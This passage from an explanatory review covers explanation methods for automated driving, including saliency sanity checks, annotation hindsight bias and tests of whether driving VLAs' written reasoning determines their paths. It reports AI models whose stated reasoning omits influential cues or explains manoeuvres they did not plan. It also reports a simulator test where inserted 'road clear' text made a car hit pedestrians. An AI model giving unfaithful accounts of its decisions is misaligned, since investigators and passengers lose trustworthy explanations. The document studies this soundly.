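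A newer system from Berlin does much better. Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, combined a camera with low-resolution lidar. With a confidence threshold near zero, the camera network found about 90% of roadworks objects, but it also produced false alarms that could make a car brake unnecessarily. A threshold of 0.7 or more removed nearly all the false alarms but reduced the share of barriers found to 76%. Most of the missed objects were far away. The researchers expect the system to find them as the car gets closer, but misses of this kind cause late braking.

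The Berlin system also ignores anything more than 50 m away, to avoid confusing roadworks with distant walls. At 50 km/h, a car could stop gently from that distance. The invented car, at 90 km/h, would need to brake at 8.3 m/s², which is more than the 7 m/s² assumed for it earlier. If it relied on this system alone, it would brake too late to stop before the cones, even in dry weather. A commercial car with better sensors should detect cones from further away, and Wullrich and colleagues say their own lidar detects them only at very short range.

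The car also has to interpret what it detects, and roadworks can change as it approaches. Ghosh and colleagues show a worker turning a sign from "STOP" to "SLOW" as a lorry passes. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) criticises most existing systems for judging each frame separately, without tracking whether the car is approaching roadworks or already inside them. *WorkDrive* (2026) says that temporary layouts don't follow the patterns that driving systems rely on elsewhere. These problems would produce something like Case B, where the car is slow to recognise the closure in any weather.

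Inaccurate maps can also make roadworks harder to detect. Wullrich and colleagues compared eleven Berlin construction sites with the city's official online map. The map listed nine of them, but no entry matched the actual site. Some entries failed to show that a whole lane was closed, and others were misplaced by about half a block. On one street, the researchers detected roadworks in November 2024, but the map showed none until late April 2025. The outdated map in the first version of the invented example is therefore a realistic alternative to the rain explanation.

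### Rain and roadworks in the same test

No published study appears to have measured how falling rain changes the distance at which a driving system detects roadworks. The closest is a US government track test from July 2020, which Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz describe in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*. Two production cars with driver assistance approached a line of roadworks barrels at 72 km/h that led a full lane to the left, across a solid line. The researchers planned at least seven runs in each condition. They wetted the road with water trucks, so no rain fell on the sensors.

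Car A, which had a single forward-facing camera and a radar, did not detect the barrels on either the dry or the wet road. Car B, with eight cameras and a radar, had mixed results on the dry road and on the wet road in daylight. It had difficulty on the wet road at night, with glare from overhead lights. There was no dry run at night, so the test can't separate the effect of the water from the effects of darkness and glare.

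Car A missed the barrels in the dry. If it had also failed to respond to them on a wet day, "the rain hid the barrels" would have sounded reasonable to its owner but could have been wrong. These were 2020 driver-assistance systems working outside their intended conditions, so the result does not show how often a current automated driving system would fail in this way.

*WZPlanner* (2026) includes computer-generated roadworks scenes in varied weather and visibility. Researchers could use scenes like these to compare detection of the same roadworks with and without rain. They would still need to check the results with real sensors in real rain.

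### From a rain rate to a single drive

Even a precise rain rate would leave a lot of uncertainty about what happened to one car's sensors. The Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's weather service and measurement institute, pointed cameras, lidars and radars at fixed targets in natural weather at a field site in Cardington. Their *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) reports that the same rain rate can weaken a radar signal by very different amounts, because the loss depends strongly on drop size. The difference matters most near the limit of a sensor's range, where a distant cone would be.

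At the same site, a lidar measured three identical targets at 16, 53 and 69 m on a day of torrential rain, moderate rain and then fog. In effectively the same weather, one target's signal could rise while another's fell and the third's stayed the same. The researchers suggest that small details of the viewing angle, and water on the sensor and targets, contribute to such differences. Someone who knew only that it had rained at 10 mm/h could not tell whether the signal from a particular row of cones had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

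A general finding can still make the rain explanation more or less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car reacts late to 10 of every 100 roadworks in dry weather and to 15 of every 100 in rain. If rain never prevents a late reaction, about 10 of the 15 would have happened anyway, and an engineer who blamed rain every time would be wrong in two cases out of three. If the car instead reacted late to 60 of every 100 in rain, rain would have caused about 50 of those late reactions, and blaming it would usually be right. Neither pair of figures would show whether rain caused a particular late reaction.

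## How are explanations produced after the event?

General figures on rain and roadworks cannot establish why a particular car braked late as it approached roadworks in the rain. Someone has to work that out from what the car recorded. Researchers have built several kinds of tool for this, which differ mainly in their input: camera pixels, a list of detected objects, a simulation of the traffic, or sentences that people wrote about other drives. The input limits the causes a tool can identify. Some tools could not identify rain even if it had caused the late braking, and others could give it as the cause on very little evidence.

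### Heat maps

A heat map, which papers usually call a saliency map, colours a camera image according to how strongly each part influenced a network's output. The simplest kind uses a gradient. If x is the list of pixel values and S(x) is the network's score for a decision such as "brake", the map plots ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the score would change with a small change in each pixel. For the invented car, an engineer could compute this map for the frame in which the car began to brake, and might well see a bright patch on the cones.

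The patch does not prove that the network braked for the cones, although it looks as if it does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change drastically. Plain gradient maps did change, as did maps from GradCAM, a method that works on a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network was random.

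In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones, so its decisions have no sensible reasons behind them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look convincing to anyone who did not know the labels had been shuffled.

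The methods that failed produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training or a network. Because cones have sharp outlines and strong colours, such a method would probably highlight them in any photograph, whether or not the car's network had responded to them.

Visual inspection can mislead with other methods too. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the classification, stopped correlating with the original map almost as soon as randomisation began.

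*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. On purpose-built images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, Guided Backpropagation passed just as plain gradients did. A method's result on photographs of birds may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves on wet roads. Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to object detectors, which are closer to a car's perception than image classifiers are, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to support a newer kind of map. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that the map is correct, and in general nobody knows what the correct map would be.

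A deletion test intervenes on the image by removing part of it and checking whether the output changes. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier driving study that filtered out highlighted regions with no significant effect on the output, which removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels. They did not apply this filter to their own maps, and they acknowledge that unfiltered regions may have no causal effect. However, a grey rectangle in place of the cones is unlike anything on a real road, so the network may react to the rectangle as well as to the missing cones.

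Even if the hypothetical car's map passes every test, the patch shows only that the cones mattered in the frame where braking began, not when the car detected them. The engineer could compute a map for every earlier frame and look for when the patch appears. But in the driving network that Kim and colleagues built, the weights across the image always add up to one. Some region therefore gets a high weight in every frame, and a patch can brighten just because the rest of the scene matters less.

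Designers can also change how concentrated the map is. Kim and colleagues did this by adding a penalty during training. The strongest penalty produced the most concentrated maps but also the largest average error in predicted acceleration, which rose from 2.29 to 5.02 m/s².

Rain is particularly hard to show on a heat map, which ranks parts of the image. A large drop on the lens might appear as a patch, but falling rain lowers contrast across the whole image, leaving no particular part to highlight.

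### Edited images

A different approach is to look for a change to the image that would change the decision. The 2021 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* gives the example of asking how a scene would have to differ for the vehicle to keep driving instead of stopping. One method in the survey removes objects from the scene until the decision changes from "Stop" to "Go". Another, STEEX, uses a generative model (a network that produces realistic images) to alter the scene's style, such as its colours and textures, while keeping its layout, so that the driving network makes a different decision. Zemni and colleagues later developed this approach further in OCTET.

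For the invented car, the engineer could take a frame from 120 m before the cones, where the car was still holding its speed, and search for an edited version that would make the network brake. The edited image might show a dry road and brighter cones. Unlike a heat map, this image could point to the weather as a cause.

However, the edit would probably change several things at once, including the road surface, the light and the sharpness of the cones. The changed decision would show that the combination was enough, but the engineer would have to undo the changes one by one to find which mattered. Other edits might work equally well. If the network also braked when the lorry ahead had its brake lights on, that would be an accurate finding about the network, but it would not explain why the car braked late.

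A search that keeps the layout fixed also can't reveal that the layout was the problem in Case B, where the planner was slow because the cones appeared from further away to run along the edge of the road. A single edited frame leaves out the tracker, which in the earlier illustration turned a few missed detections into a delay of more than two seconds. Counterfactual replay is meant to test the tracker's effect, which requires the whole sequence.

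### Sentences built from the log

Passengers want explanations in sentences, and a program can build these from objects that the car's perception system has already labelled. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) developed a method that produces explanations of the basic form "the car did X because of observations Y and road rule Z".

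The data came from a sensor-equipped car that a driving instructor drove around London. Annotators labelled the road users in the video by type, movement and position, and marked those that had influenced the driving. Omeiza turned the labels into a table with one row per video frame and columns for traffic lights, the car's own lane, the lanes beside it and the car's next planned action. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then learned to predict from each row whether the car would stop, move, or change lanes to the left or right.

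To explain a prediction, the program picks a representative tree and follows the branches that led to the predicted action. It keeps the conditions that contributed most and converts them into English using fixed phrases. It can also find the nearest branch that ends in a different action and report which condition would have had to differ.

This works well when the trees themselves made the decision. In another part of the thesis, a random forest estimated the risk of collision with a nearby vehicle as 0.49. According to the program, one condition for a risk below 0.3 was that the other vehicle travel faster than 6.8 m/s. When Omeiza set that vehicle's speed to 7 m/s, the estimate fell to 0.26, as predicted from the explanation.

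For driving actions, though, the trees are a stand-in for whatever controls the car. They learned to imitate its behaviour from outside, and they predicted the right action for 75% of the test frames. In one clip, the car changed lanes to the right but the trees predicted that it would move on, so the program explained a manoeuvre that the car did not perform. The program reported more uncertainty in the trees' prediction for this clip than for the other examples. But low uncertainty wouldn't show that an explanation was faithful, because the trees could make a confident prediction for reasons that played no part in the car's decision. Omeiza calls the results "approximate explanations" and says that their faithfulness can't be guaranteed.

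For the invented car, the program might produce "the car stopped because there was a roadblock in its lane". The table has no column for weather and no category for braking late, so the explanation could not mention the rain or the late braking that the passenger complained about. Even expecting it to mention the roadblock is optimistic, because only eight of the 35,729 boxes that the annotators drew around objects were in the "other" category that includes roadblocks.

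A larger dataset could fix some of this, but the program would still take perception's output as given. If the cones entered the list of objects at 90 m, the explanation would start at 90 m. Omeiza acknowledges this limit. The method is meant for passengers, and the thesis leaves out incident investigation, which would require examining perception itself.

### Sentences built from simulated alternatives

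A log records only what happened. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a program called CEMA that simulates alternatives. When a passenger asks about a manoeuvre, CEMA goes back to a point before it began and simulates the traffic from there 100 times, varying the behaviour of the other vehicles. It records whether the car repeats the manoeuvre in each run. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then identifies which behaviours of the other vehicles best predict the manoeuvre, and CEMA reports these as causes.

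In the paper's main example, a vehicle cuts in front of the automated car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA first explains that the lane change lets the car reach its destination sooner, a purpose it finds by comparing runs with and without the lane change on measures such as travel time and collisions. When questioned further, it gives the mechanism, that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating. It still identified the main causes when the number of vehicles was increased to 20, with 180 possible features to choose from.

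Gyevnar and colleagues judged correctness by comparing CEMA's explanations with those of the researchers who had designed the planner. This is better evidence than a passenger's opinion because the designers knew how the planner worked, but it covers only four traffic scenarios. In a separate test of plausibility, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as explanations written by other members of the public, and reported slightly more trust in automated vehicles after seeing explanations.

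CEMA's features cover only how vehicles move, for example whether one is braking, stopped or slower than the automated car. The evaluation also assumed that the car knew the position and speed of every vehicle around it. In the invented example, CEMA could attribute the late braking to a van close behind, but not to a failure to detect the cones, because nothing in the simulation is hard to detect.

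An engineer could add the missing parts, because the method works with any features that the simulator can represent. Suppose the engineer added rain and its effect on detection, then ran 50 wet and 50 dry approaches. In Case A, the car would brake hard in the wet runs and gently in the dry ones, so rain would stand out as the cause. In Case B, it would brake equally hard in all 100 runs, so rain would make no difference. Simulation could therefore separate two cases that look identical in the log. But the engineer would first have to specify how much later this car detects roadworks in rain, which is part of what investigators are trying to establish.

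### Text generators trained on human commentary

In 2018, Kim and colleagues built a text generator that takes in video features and the driving network's outputs for acceleration and change of course, and produces a description such as "the car slows down" followed by a reason. It needs neither a list of objects nor a simulator. They trained it on text annotations of more than 26,000 actions in 6,984 dashcam clips, about 77 hours of driving.

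The annotators could only guess why the human drivers they watched acted as they did, whereas Omeiza's driving instructor commented on his own driving as he drove. Kim and colleagues argue that the guesses still reflect typical causes of human driving, since a turn sign in view is good evidence of why a driver turned. That is reasonable for ordinary driving, but it doesn't clearly extend to something as unusual as a late reaction to roadworks.

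Kim and colleagues tried two ways of tying the explanation generator to the driving network's attention. In the strong version, the generator uses the driving network's own attention weights. In the weaker version, it is penalized during training for weighting different regions from the driving network. In one clip, the driving network gave weight to a vehicle in front. The tied generators described the car as slowing because that vehicle was moving slowly, while an untied version described the car as turning right.

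Three human judges rated explanations for 250 clips. Overall, a majority of the judges accepted 64.0% of the explanations from the untied generator, 62.4% from the strongly tied one and 66.0% from the weakly tied one. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The generator with no connection to the driving network's attention was therefore about as convincing as the two that had one, as Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations would suggest.

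The training text is also a poor source on timing. When two annotators labelled the same clip, the periods they marked for an action overlapped by 63% on average (shared time divided by the total time marked by either). A generator trained on such labels has little basis for determining whether a car braked 2.4 seconds late. It might mention the rain without having any measurement of the rain's effect.

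### Explaining a decision with hindsight

The Berkeley annotators could pause, rewind and skip ahead in the video, so they could see what the driver did next before writing down why. Many newer datasets also make the outcome available, but to a large AI model that writes the explanations and receives the recorded path as input. Developers then train driving VLAs on these explanations. An annotator or model with access to the outcome may look for something that justifies it.

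For *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose 100 recorded scenes in which the vehicle braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. They had one large vision-language model explain each scene twice, from the same 12 images, vehicle motion data and instructions. The two prompts differed only in that one also contained the path the vehicle actually took over the next five seconds, as a list of ten positions. Both times, they instructed the model to work out a decision from the scene, rather than to justify a known action.

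Two people then scored all 200 explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them. They recorded a severe hallucination when an explanation invented an object, event, traffic control or interaction that mattered to the decision. They found severe hallucinations in 29% of the explanations written without the path and 50% of those written with it. In one case, the model given the path cited a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. When the raters compared the two explanations of each scene, they preferred the one written without the path in 60.5% of judgments and the one written with it in 24%. The rest were ties.

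Only the path changed, so the comparison isolates its effect. However, it used one model and two raters, and the scenes were deliberately difficult, so the gap might be smaller in routine driving. The raters also compared each explanation with the visible scene, not with the internal workings of any system, so their scores do not measure faithfulness. Even the better of the two methods had a 29% rate of severe invention, which is high.

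Hiding the path is practical when researchers are producing training text, because they can check the model's decision against the recording afterwards, but it is much less practical for answering a passenger. The question "Why did the car brake so late?" already reveals that the car braked and that somebody thought it was late, so any answer starts with some hindsight. A model given this question and video of a wet road has a strong cue to give rain as the reason.

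A second experiment in the same paper suggests that models can learn the habit from their training text. Huang and colleagues gave models a set of possible paths and asked them to pick the one the vehicle had taken. One model chose correctly 28.1% of the time when it saw the options along with the scene, and 56.6% when it first had to decide what to do from the scene alone. The researchers then trained copies of this model on a larger model's answers. Copies trained on answers written with the options in view scored 0.620 on a measure of causal reasoning, compared with 0.909 for copies trained on answers from the decide-first procedure. Another AI model assigned these scores, but the paper reports that they agreed strongly with human ones.

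### NVIDIA's rules against using the future

NVIDIA criticises earlier driving datasets for showing annotators the entire video, which let them cite causes that had not yet occurred when the driver acted. To make the Chain of Causation labels used to train *Alpamayo-R1*, its driving VLA, NVIDIA divides each clip at a keyframe, usually half a second before the vehicle changes its behaviour. In the first stage, human annotators see only the two seconds before the keyframe and list whatever might affect the decision. In the second, they also see the next six seconds, choose the decision from a fixed list, and write an explanation that may cite only route instructions, traffic rules and the causes they have already listed.

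This is a stronger safeguard than free access to the video, because an annotator can't attribute braking to a pedestrian who stepped out three seconds later. A second annotator checks each label, and auditors review 10–20% of them. One of their rules is to prefer the immediate cause over background conditions, such as a stopped vehicle directly ahead over the red light further on. Weather and construction are both permitted causes, but an annotator following this rule would probably choose the cones over the rain for the invented car.

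Humans write only about a tenth of the labels, and a large model such as GPT-5 writes the rest. The model is told to observe the same time limits, but it also receives the later video and the vehicle's path. The instructions may not be enough, since the model in Huang and colleagues' experiment was also told to reason from the scene and still invented more when given the path. However, Huang and colleagues did not test NVIDIA's format, which is more structured. By NVIDIA's own measure, structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on whether the stated cause and effect were valid. GPT-5 did the scoring, and it agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time.

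The rules prevent annotators from citing events that happened too late, but they do not help much when the vehicle reacted too late, because its reaction determines where the keyframe falls. In the invented example, the car decides to brake at 90 m and begins to slow half a second later, so the keyframe would be at 90 m. The two seconds before it cover the stretch from 140 m to 90 m. On a dry day the car would have detected the cones at 150 m, so the moment when it should have reacted lies just outside the annotator's first view. The label would explain why the car braked when it did, probably by citing the cones, but not why it had not braked sooner.

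NVIDIA's human annotators also discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving. This makes sense for teaching a model to drive, but it removes many of the cases in which an explanation would matter most. A model trained on these labels will therefore have few examples of how to explain poor driving, such as late braking that a passenger asks about, whether or not the reasoning it learns from them affects its path.

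## Does a driving model's stated reasoning determine its path?

Suppose the invented car runs on a driving VLA, and its log shows that the model wrote "Slow down because cones block the lane" just before braking. This stated reasoning may not be why the car braked. The model learned to produce such sentences from explanations written after the outcome was known, and it might have planned the same path without writing anything. Researchers can test whether the sentence affects the path with an intervention, a deliberate change to one input or intermediate step with the rest held fixed. They change the sentence, leave the camera images alone, and measure how far the planned path moves.

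The method comes from research on language models. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts that favoured a particular answer. According to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), these cues shifted answers by up to 36%, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead altered the reasoning, cutting it short or inserting mistakes, to see whether the answer changed. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered the input again, using newer models, and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

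Researchers can change a model's input to show that its stated reasoning leaves out something that affected the output, or edit the reasoning itself to test whether it affects the output. Most of the language-model tests were easy to score because an answer either changes or stays the same. A planned path can move by a centimetre or by 50 m, so driving researchers also have to decide how much movement counts as a change.

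### How the text reaches the path

The language model in Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving VLA, reads the inputs and writes one sentence of reasoning. As it does so, it stores intermediate results for every piece of input and every word in a memory called the key-value cache. A separate action head then turns random noise into a path over several steps. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action head draws on the whole cache of the matching layer in the language model, so it has access to both the words and the images.

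According to Manalu and colleagues, AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with special tokens that stand for movements, rather than using a separate action head. It predicts each movement from everything earlier in the sequence, including the reasoning.

In three rounds, ORION describes the scene, lists the important objects and states a driving decision. In a fourth, its language model condenses the images and all three answers into a planning token, a list of numbers from which a planner generates the path. The answers can affect the path only through this token.

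All three designs allow the text to influence the path, but none of them requires it to.

### Training a model without its reasoning

Training a model without any reasoning is one way to find out whether reasoning helps it drive. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built the DriveMind dataset from about 50,000 samples of real driving, with reasoning written by GPT-4.1. They trained copies of the same model on versions of the data with different parts missing, then tested each copy on 14 types of scene, with 200 scenes of each type. The score below, out of 100, compares the first three seconds of the planned path with what the human driver did.

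| What the copy was trained without | Score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 92.6 | 2.2% |
| Reasoning | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| Reasoning and images | 92.9 | 2.5% |
| Motion history | 82.8 | 5.1% |
| Motion history and current motion | 57.7 | 5.3% |
| Motion history, current motion and route | 54.6 | 6.6% |

Removing the reasoning barely changed the score, and removing the images as well made no further difference. Removing only the motion history lowered the score by about ten points, and removing all the motion and route information lowered it by 38.

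A blind model can score this well because most driving continues what the car was already doing. In the invented lane closure, it would drive into the cones without slowing, but that failure would barely change an average over 2,800 mostly less demanding scenes. The equal scores show that reasoning added little on this test. They are weaker evidence about roadworks, where continuing as before is wrong.

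A copy trained without reasoning may also learn to compensate for its absence, which would leave open whether a copy trained with reasoning uses it. Song and colleagues tested this directly, although Manalu and colleagues describe the study as lacking such a test. They took the copy trained on everything and replaced the driving decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. Replacing the images with ones from a contradictory scene had just as little effect.

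When the researchers mirrored the car's recorded sideways movement, so that a past drift to the left became a drift to the right, the planned manoeuvre changed direction too. In every output they checked by hand, the text still gave reasons for going in the original direction, which the images supported. A passenger would have read a sensible explanation of a manoeuvre the car was not planning to make.

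Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a network gives to earlier parts of its sequence. In the final layer, 27% of the path's attention went to the motion and route data, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. These figures come from a copy of the model with some additional training. Replacing the decision in a closely related copy's reasoning hardly affected its driving, so the 19% is still a reason to be careful about using attention as evidence of influence.

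The additional training was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding its better outputs. It did not strengthen the link between reasoning and path. The training rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and correctly formatted output, all of which a model could produce without basing its path on its written reasoning.

### Replacing the text in a simulator

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested ORION and two versions of Alpamayo (R1 and 1.5) in the CARLA driving simulator. They replaced each model's text with their own before the model planned its path. To check that the procedure itself didn't change the path, they first reinserted the model's original text. Alpamayo's path did not change, and ORION's changed by less than 2 mm, so any larger change had to come from the new text.

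For ORION, researchers took a text that the model had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty street. The text described a clear road and recommended maintaining speed. Yet inserting it shortened the distance that the model planned to cover in the next three seconds in 81.9% of steps, and by 0.44 m on average over all steps. Because this change went against the text's recommendation, it does not show that the model's stated reasoning controls the car.

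The researchers then shuffled the words into random order. The shuffled text shortened the path in 81.4% of steps, by an average of 0.43 m. When they replaced every word with "depicts", a word that appeared in all of ORION's texts on that route, the average reduction almost doubled, to 0.85 m. With 150 repetitions in each of the three answers it reached 3.7 m, and 5.3 m on a second, suburban route. (Length did not act entirely smoothly. Three repetitions made the path slightly longer, and on the first street 50 had less effect than 30.)

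Texts reporting a pedestrian in the lane or a red light, which should have slowed ORION, made it plan longer paths, and its average speed over a whole drive rose from 6.5 to about 8.2 m/s. The text therefore affects ORION's path, but the text's meaning does not seem to determine how. An investigator who checked only whether new text changed the path would have missed this.

The meaning of the inserted sentence affected how far Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel. On the empty street, a sentence about stopping for a stationary car shortened the planned distance at two seconds by 0.39 m, and one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 m. A sentence about accelerating because the road was clear lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the researchers inserted the stationary-car sentence at every step of a continuous drive, the vehicle was 20.1 m behind its usual position after 5.9 s.

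They also tried the reverse, placing real obstacles in the simulated road and inserting text that said the road was clear. Without this text, the vehicle always stopped. With it, the vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the text had no effect. The text could override the images when the obstacle was small or off to one side, but not when it took up most of the view. In this respect, a row of distant cones may resemble the pedestrian at the kerb more than it resembles the stopped car.

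### Editing the model's own text

Inserted text may differ from what a model would normally write, and a model may react to unfamiliar wording as well as to meaning. Manalu and colleagues dealt with this by editing each model's own reasoning and comparing every edit with a paraphrase. For one scene, their measure is

Δ = d(a_edit, a_own) − d(a_para, a_own)

Here a_own is the path the model plans from its original text, a_edit is the path after an edit, and a_para is the path after a rewording that keeps the meaning. The displacement error d is the average distance in metres between matching points of two paths. Δ is the part of the path's movement after an edit that wording alone does not explain. In an invented example, if negating a decision moved the path by 0.9 m and rewording it moved the path by 0.3 m, Δ would be 0.6 m.

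The researchers changed the decision in the text in three ways: they had a language model rewrite it (for example, from a nudge left to a nudge right), negated it with a fixed template, or replaced it with a decision from another scene. As controls, they deleted the text or replaced it with filler of the same length. For scale, they also blanked the cameras. They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset based on nuScenes, and ran AutoVLA and both versions of Alpamayo on 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table gives the average Δ in metres for each change to the text, and the displacement error for blanking the cameras.

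| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | Copied in | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

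AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning. For ORION, this agrees with the result of shuffling words in the simulator, and the agreement is more convincing because Manalu and colleagues used images of real roads. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded substantially to all three changes of meaning. These changes moved its path 14% to 19% as much as blanking its cameras did.

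Surprisingly, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's sentence moved its path no more than rewording it did. On average, the model planned much the same path without the sentence, although a contradictory sentence could change the path. So even for the model whose text has the clearest influence, the logged sentence may accompany a path the model would have planned anyway. An investigator could check a particular case by deleting the sentence and rerunning the model.

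In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues digitally removed from the images an object that the model's original reasoning had named, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They then had the models write new reasoning. It never treated the missing object as still there, which suggests that the reasoning does follow what the cameras show. However, the path did not always follow the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 originally wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same.

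### Why the studies seem to disagree

Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning "strongly causal", while Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and behaviour are only weakly coupled in the models they tested, including this one. They disagree partly because they judge the size of the effect differently. Nguyen and colleagues use a statistic that divides the average effect by its variability, so a small but consistent effect can score high. Manalu and colleagues compare the effect with that of blanking the cameras.

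The results are fairly close in metres. A car that loses 0.39 m over two seconds of steady braking is slowing at about 0.2 m/s². If it continued for 6.4 s, the length of Alpamayo's planned path, the displacement error would be about 1.3 m, compared with 0.64 m for the strongest edit in the table. Both are small next to the error of about 27 m that results if the invented car brakes at 4.0 m/s² for 6.4 s instead of holding its speed. This comparison is rough because the table averages over many scenes in which a different decision would have required only a small movement.

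But small changes can add up. The simulated car fell 20 m behind because the same sentence was present each time the model planned again. A single edited plan does not measure this accumulated effect. If the invented car's stated reasoning described the road as clear at every step from 150 m to 90 m, the text could have contributed more to the late braking than we would estimate from any one plan.

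Blanking the cameras is also an imperfect basis for comparison, because a model with no images still has the car's recent motion and can continue along roughly the same path, as the blind copy in Song and colleagues' study did. That may be why blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by only 3.28 m. If it had moved the path further, the same text edits would have produced lower percentages.

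The simulator probably exaggerated the text's influence on Alpamayo. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, so CARLA's computer-generated images were unfamiliar to it, and Nguyen and colleagues expect a model to rely more on text when it interprets the images poorly. They therefore treat their figures for Alpamayo as upper limits. This does not apply to ORION, whose training data came from CARLA.

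Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference between the two versions of Alpamayo. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a training stage that rewards agreement between the text and the path, but according to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 model that NVIDIA released skipped this stage, while version 1.5 went through it. In the simulator, the sentence about a stationary car shortened R1's path by 0.07 m and version 1.5's by 0.39 m. On real images, negating the decision moved R1's path by 0.10 m and version 1.5's by 0.60 m. Reinforcement learning had no such effect in Song and colleagues' study, perhaps because it never rewarded agreement.

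Manalu and colleagues write that the two versions differ only in this later training, but Nguyen and colleagues write that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, these changes could explain part of the improvement.

Chembu and colleagues report a result that conflicts with the others. They gave Alpamayo 1.5 five contradictory texts, including one that ordered an emergency stop, for a scene in which the vehicle accelerates through a green light. The path did not change, even when they hid the images and the motion history from the model. Since they used only one scene, this cannot outweigh results from hundreds of scenes. It is also odd that the text had no influence when the model had almost no other input, and a fault in inserting the text would have produced the same result. But the text may really have no effect in some scenes,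 which would be a reason to test it in the scene under investigation rather than rely on an average.

### Agreement between text and path

A simpler check is to compare the text with the path. A clear contradiction is worth investigating, but agreement is weak evidence that the text influenced the path, because both depend on the same images.

The experiments show that agreement between a model's text and its path can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the two agreed about accelerating, holding speed or slowing. ORION's text and path agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance, yet nonsense text worked on it as well as meaningful sentences did. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text, but its agreement fell to 13% at 10 to 20 m from a stopped car in its lane. It had started braking early and was already crawling by then, while its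 text still called for slowing down.

Manalu and colleagues found the same pattern for left and right. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path ended on the side its text had stated in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet inserting another scene's decision moved its path by only 0.01 m more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo 1.5, the model most sensitive to meaning, matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance.

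The Alpamayo figure may be too harsh. The researchers judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right of where it began, so a bend in the road can easily outweigh a small movement within a lane. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left to avoid a bin, but its path, on a road that curved right, ended 6.58 m to the right of its initial heading. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car had moved left as stated, from 0.96 m right of centre to 0.54 m left of it.

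Yu and colleagues had people judge Alpamayo 1.5's paths with the video and other context available, and 74 of 100 matched the text. This figure is not directly comparable with 71 of 155, because they included other manoeuvres, such as stopping and following, and had already excluded texts that were unsafe, illogical or wrong about the scene. It still suggests that bends account for some of the apparent contradictions. AutoVLA may have been easier to score, because its left and right paths typically ended about 7 m apart, compared with 1 cm for Alpamayo 1.5.

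### How text can steer a car and still omit the cause

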